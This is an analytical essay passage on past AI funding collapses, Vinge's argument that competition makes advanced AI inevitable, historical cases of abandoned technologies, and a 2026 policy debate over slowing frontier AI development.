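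The report was less independent than it looked. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the Council wanted grounds to withdraw funding from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. The historian Jon Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that the Council had steered Lighthill beforehand, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. British support for AI shrank after the Council published the report in 1973.

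American AI researchers lost funding in the same period, for a reason that had little to do with AI. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. Congress worried about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War, and in 1973 it prohibited ARPA from funding work without a direct military use.

Haigh doubts that any of this amounted to a general collapse. He cites the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, which had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew by about 19 per cent a year before Lighthill's report and 23 per cent a year after it. People were not leaving the field, although membership is a poor measure of research budgets, and the famous laboratories may well have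 suffered.

The second collapse was more serious. In the early 1980s companies began to buy *expert systems*, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules. The best known, XCON, started with 480 rules and worked out which parts a customer's order for a VAX computer required. Its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), said that XCON and a related program saved more than $40 million a year. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh quotes a founder who recalled that new expert-system companies seemed to appear at a rate of one a week.

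Companies that had bought programs to replace experts then found that they had to hire other experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. At $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, which DEC could easily justify if its own figure for the savings was right. Few other companies had a use for the programs on that scale, and the market collapsed. The Pentagon had already dropped its driverless vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh describes a two-decade slump, in which references to AI in English-language books fell to less than a third of their peak and no AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010.

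### Where the work went

In 1984 Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had warned a conference about almost exactly this. In his worst case, the start-ups would fail, the sponsors would lose interest, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects. People who worked on neural networks did rename their subject, calling it machine learning or pattern recognition, partly because mainstream AI had no place for it. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook had dismissed networks that start from random connections in two sentences, saying that none had met "with any degree of success".

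The work also moved from place to place. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the few who stayed with neural networks, left the United States for Toronto in 1987 and later ran a small Canadian research programme on them. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Carnegie Mellon's driverless-vehicle group, which the Pentagon had funded, laid the groundwork for later self-driving cars. In 2001, American Heritage reported that research on imitating the brain continued, "but mostly without the old optimism".

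This fits Moravec's view that progress resumes after a collapse, but it fits premise 4 less well. Interest in AI survived, but the *means* did not grow steadily, since the typical researcher's computer stayed near 1 MIPS for three decades. Defenders of the premise should probably weaken it to the claim that effort always comes back. The collapses may even have helped. According to the summary of a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. If funding for expert systems had continued, the view in Rich's two sentences might have remained standard for longer.

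Only a few people kept neural networks going, which is harder to interpret. It may mean that an effort is almost impossible to kill if a handful of stubborn professors can preserve it, or that the field was lucky to have those professors. Somebody else would probably have revived the idea once computers were fast enough, but there is no way to test that.

Haigh also explains why AI was so vulnerable to its sponsors' changes of mind. A few laboratories did most of the prominent work, and they needed very expensive computers but had hardly anything to sell. In 2026 a few companies again do most of the leading work on very expensive computers. They have plenty to sell, so they depend less on any one government agency. But the expert-system companies also had customers, and lost them when the customers added up the cost.

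### Vinge's argument from competition

Vernor Vinge, the novelist for whom Minsky wrote an afterword, was also a mathematician at San Diego State University. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that machines of greater than human intelligence would soon take over technical progress, and wrote that if this "can happen, it will". He thought it would happen even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such great economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

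The reasoning resembles what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to go on building more powerful machines, and score the outcomes like this:

| | Rival goes on | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **You go on** | 1 for you, 1 for the rival | 4 for you, 0 for the rival |
| **You stop** | 0 for you, 4 for the rival | 3 for you, 3 for the rival |

Whatever your rival does, you score one point more by going on than by stopping. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both go on and get 1 point each, when you could each have had 3 if both had stopped. The news site Axios compared the AI labs' situation to this prisoner's dilemma in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

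The outcome depends on the scores, though, and people can change them. If a government fines each rival 2 points for going on, going on is worth −1 or 2 while stopping is still worth 0 or 3, so both rivals stop. Vinge would answer that governments are rivals too and that nobody can fine them. His argument therefore depends on whether countries could make an agreement and check that the others were keeping it.

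Training a leading model is hard to hide at present, because it takes tens of thousands of chips or more, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Vinge's argument gets stronger as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today will cost about $10 million in twenty years, and many more people could run one in secret. Better algorithms would make this happen sooner.

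He was also right that automation has no obvious stopping place. Almost every step towards a more capable machine is useful in itself, so people who want to stop before the last step have to decide which step that is. Vinge thought people couldn't prevent the outcome, but that they had some say in it. Later in the essay he compared them to someone who sets off an avalanche and has the freedom "to establish initial conditions".

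### Technologies that people gave up

Governments have sometimes chosen not to build or keep weapons that offered an enormous advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Sweden worked on a bomb and gave it up, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. This is good evidence against the idea that whoever can gain such an advantage will take it.

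It is weaker evidence against Vinge's conclusion. Everyone would have to refrain to prove him wrong, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are an even worse precedent for restraint. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

Human cloning comes closer to what Vinge thought impossible. Scottish researchers cloned a sheep in 1996, and no one is known to have cloned a person since. But a cloned baby would bring its makers little profit and no military advantage, so the temptation is small. Supersonic airliners are a similar case. Congress stopped paying for an American one in 1971, and Concorde made its last flight in 2003, mainly because it cost too much to run. These examples are evidence against the general belief that people build whatever they can, but Vinge's argument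 was about profitable machines.

Sociologists of technology have also questioned whether inventions are permanent. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American bomb designers to argue that much of the designers' skill is judgement, learned by practice, that they can't fully write down. If a generation passed without anyone designing a bomb, some of that skill would disappear and later designers would have to develop it again. The same may be true of the people who train large networks, who also rely on experience where theory is lacking. But a trained network is a file, and anyone with a copy can run it without knowing how to make another.

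In *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie argued that some trends are self-fulfilling prophecies, which continue partly because people in the industry expect them to and invest accordingly. For many years, for example, chip makers planned their factories around a shared timetable that assumed the usual rate of improvement. Moravec treated the falling price of computing almost as a natural process, like the growth of nervous systems. If MacKenzie was right, prices fell partly because people believed forecasts like Moravec's.

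Belief in inevitability can work the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, is giving Vinge's argument as a reason to build. If every company reasons this way, each one's work confirms what the others feared.

Calling a belief self-fulfilling doesn't make it false. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it will fail and all withdraw their money. Any depositor who ignores the rumour loses their savings, so telling them individually to have faith doesn't help. Deposit insurance stopped most bank runs because it removed the reason to join one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies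 the politics of technology, similarly argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Regulation can do that, but insuring American bank deposits took only one government, and regulating AI would probably take several.

### The dispute of 2026

By the summer of 2026, many of the people doing the work wanted to be able to slow it down. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI group, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They accepted Vinge's description of the race, but not that it had to continue. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance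 tools" for setting the pace, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

In the autumn, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait before using a new leading model to help build the next one, and he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and put off training its next model from November to January.

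The delay is a small counterexample to the table above, because Anthropic slowed down without any promise from its rivals. The difference between 14 days and 90 suggests how long a delay it thought it could accept. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months and stopped work during the delay, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 8 per cent and 90 days by about half. The real effect would be smaller, because the company would keep working with its older models.

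*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies can afford such rules and small ones can't. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he had asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't, as Anthropic showed, but that doesn't help a company that expects to lose its business to a less careful one. Karpf, by contrast, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and should not be the one to set the pace. Both critics were arguing about who should decide the pace, without claiming that nobody could.

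Trump's objection is closer to Vinge's. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that he opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Neither government has much reason to start slowing down if it expects the other to cheat.

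*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both parties, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, said it was too fast. But about half of the adults also wanted the government to give high priority to technological innovation, so many presumably want AI slowed rather than abandoned. Public opinion had not changed the law, either. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

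All this is good evidence that people can choose the pace of development, at least within limits, but much weaker evidence that they will choose to stop. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These statements are compatible because one company can stop without the others. In September he had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for safety research.

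A delay of that length would hardly affect the persistence argument. The people with a 2 per cent chance of success each year and a 1 per cent chance of giving up for good have a 67 per cent chance of ever succeeding. If they did nothing for two years while the risk of giving up continued, that chance would fall to 66 per cent. A ban could have a far larger effect, depending on how it ends. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. If governments enforced such a ban everywhere and those conditions were never met, premise 4 would be false for such machines, however easy they were to build.
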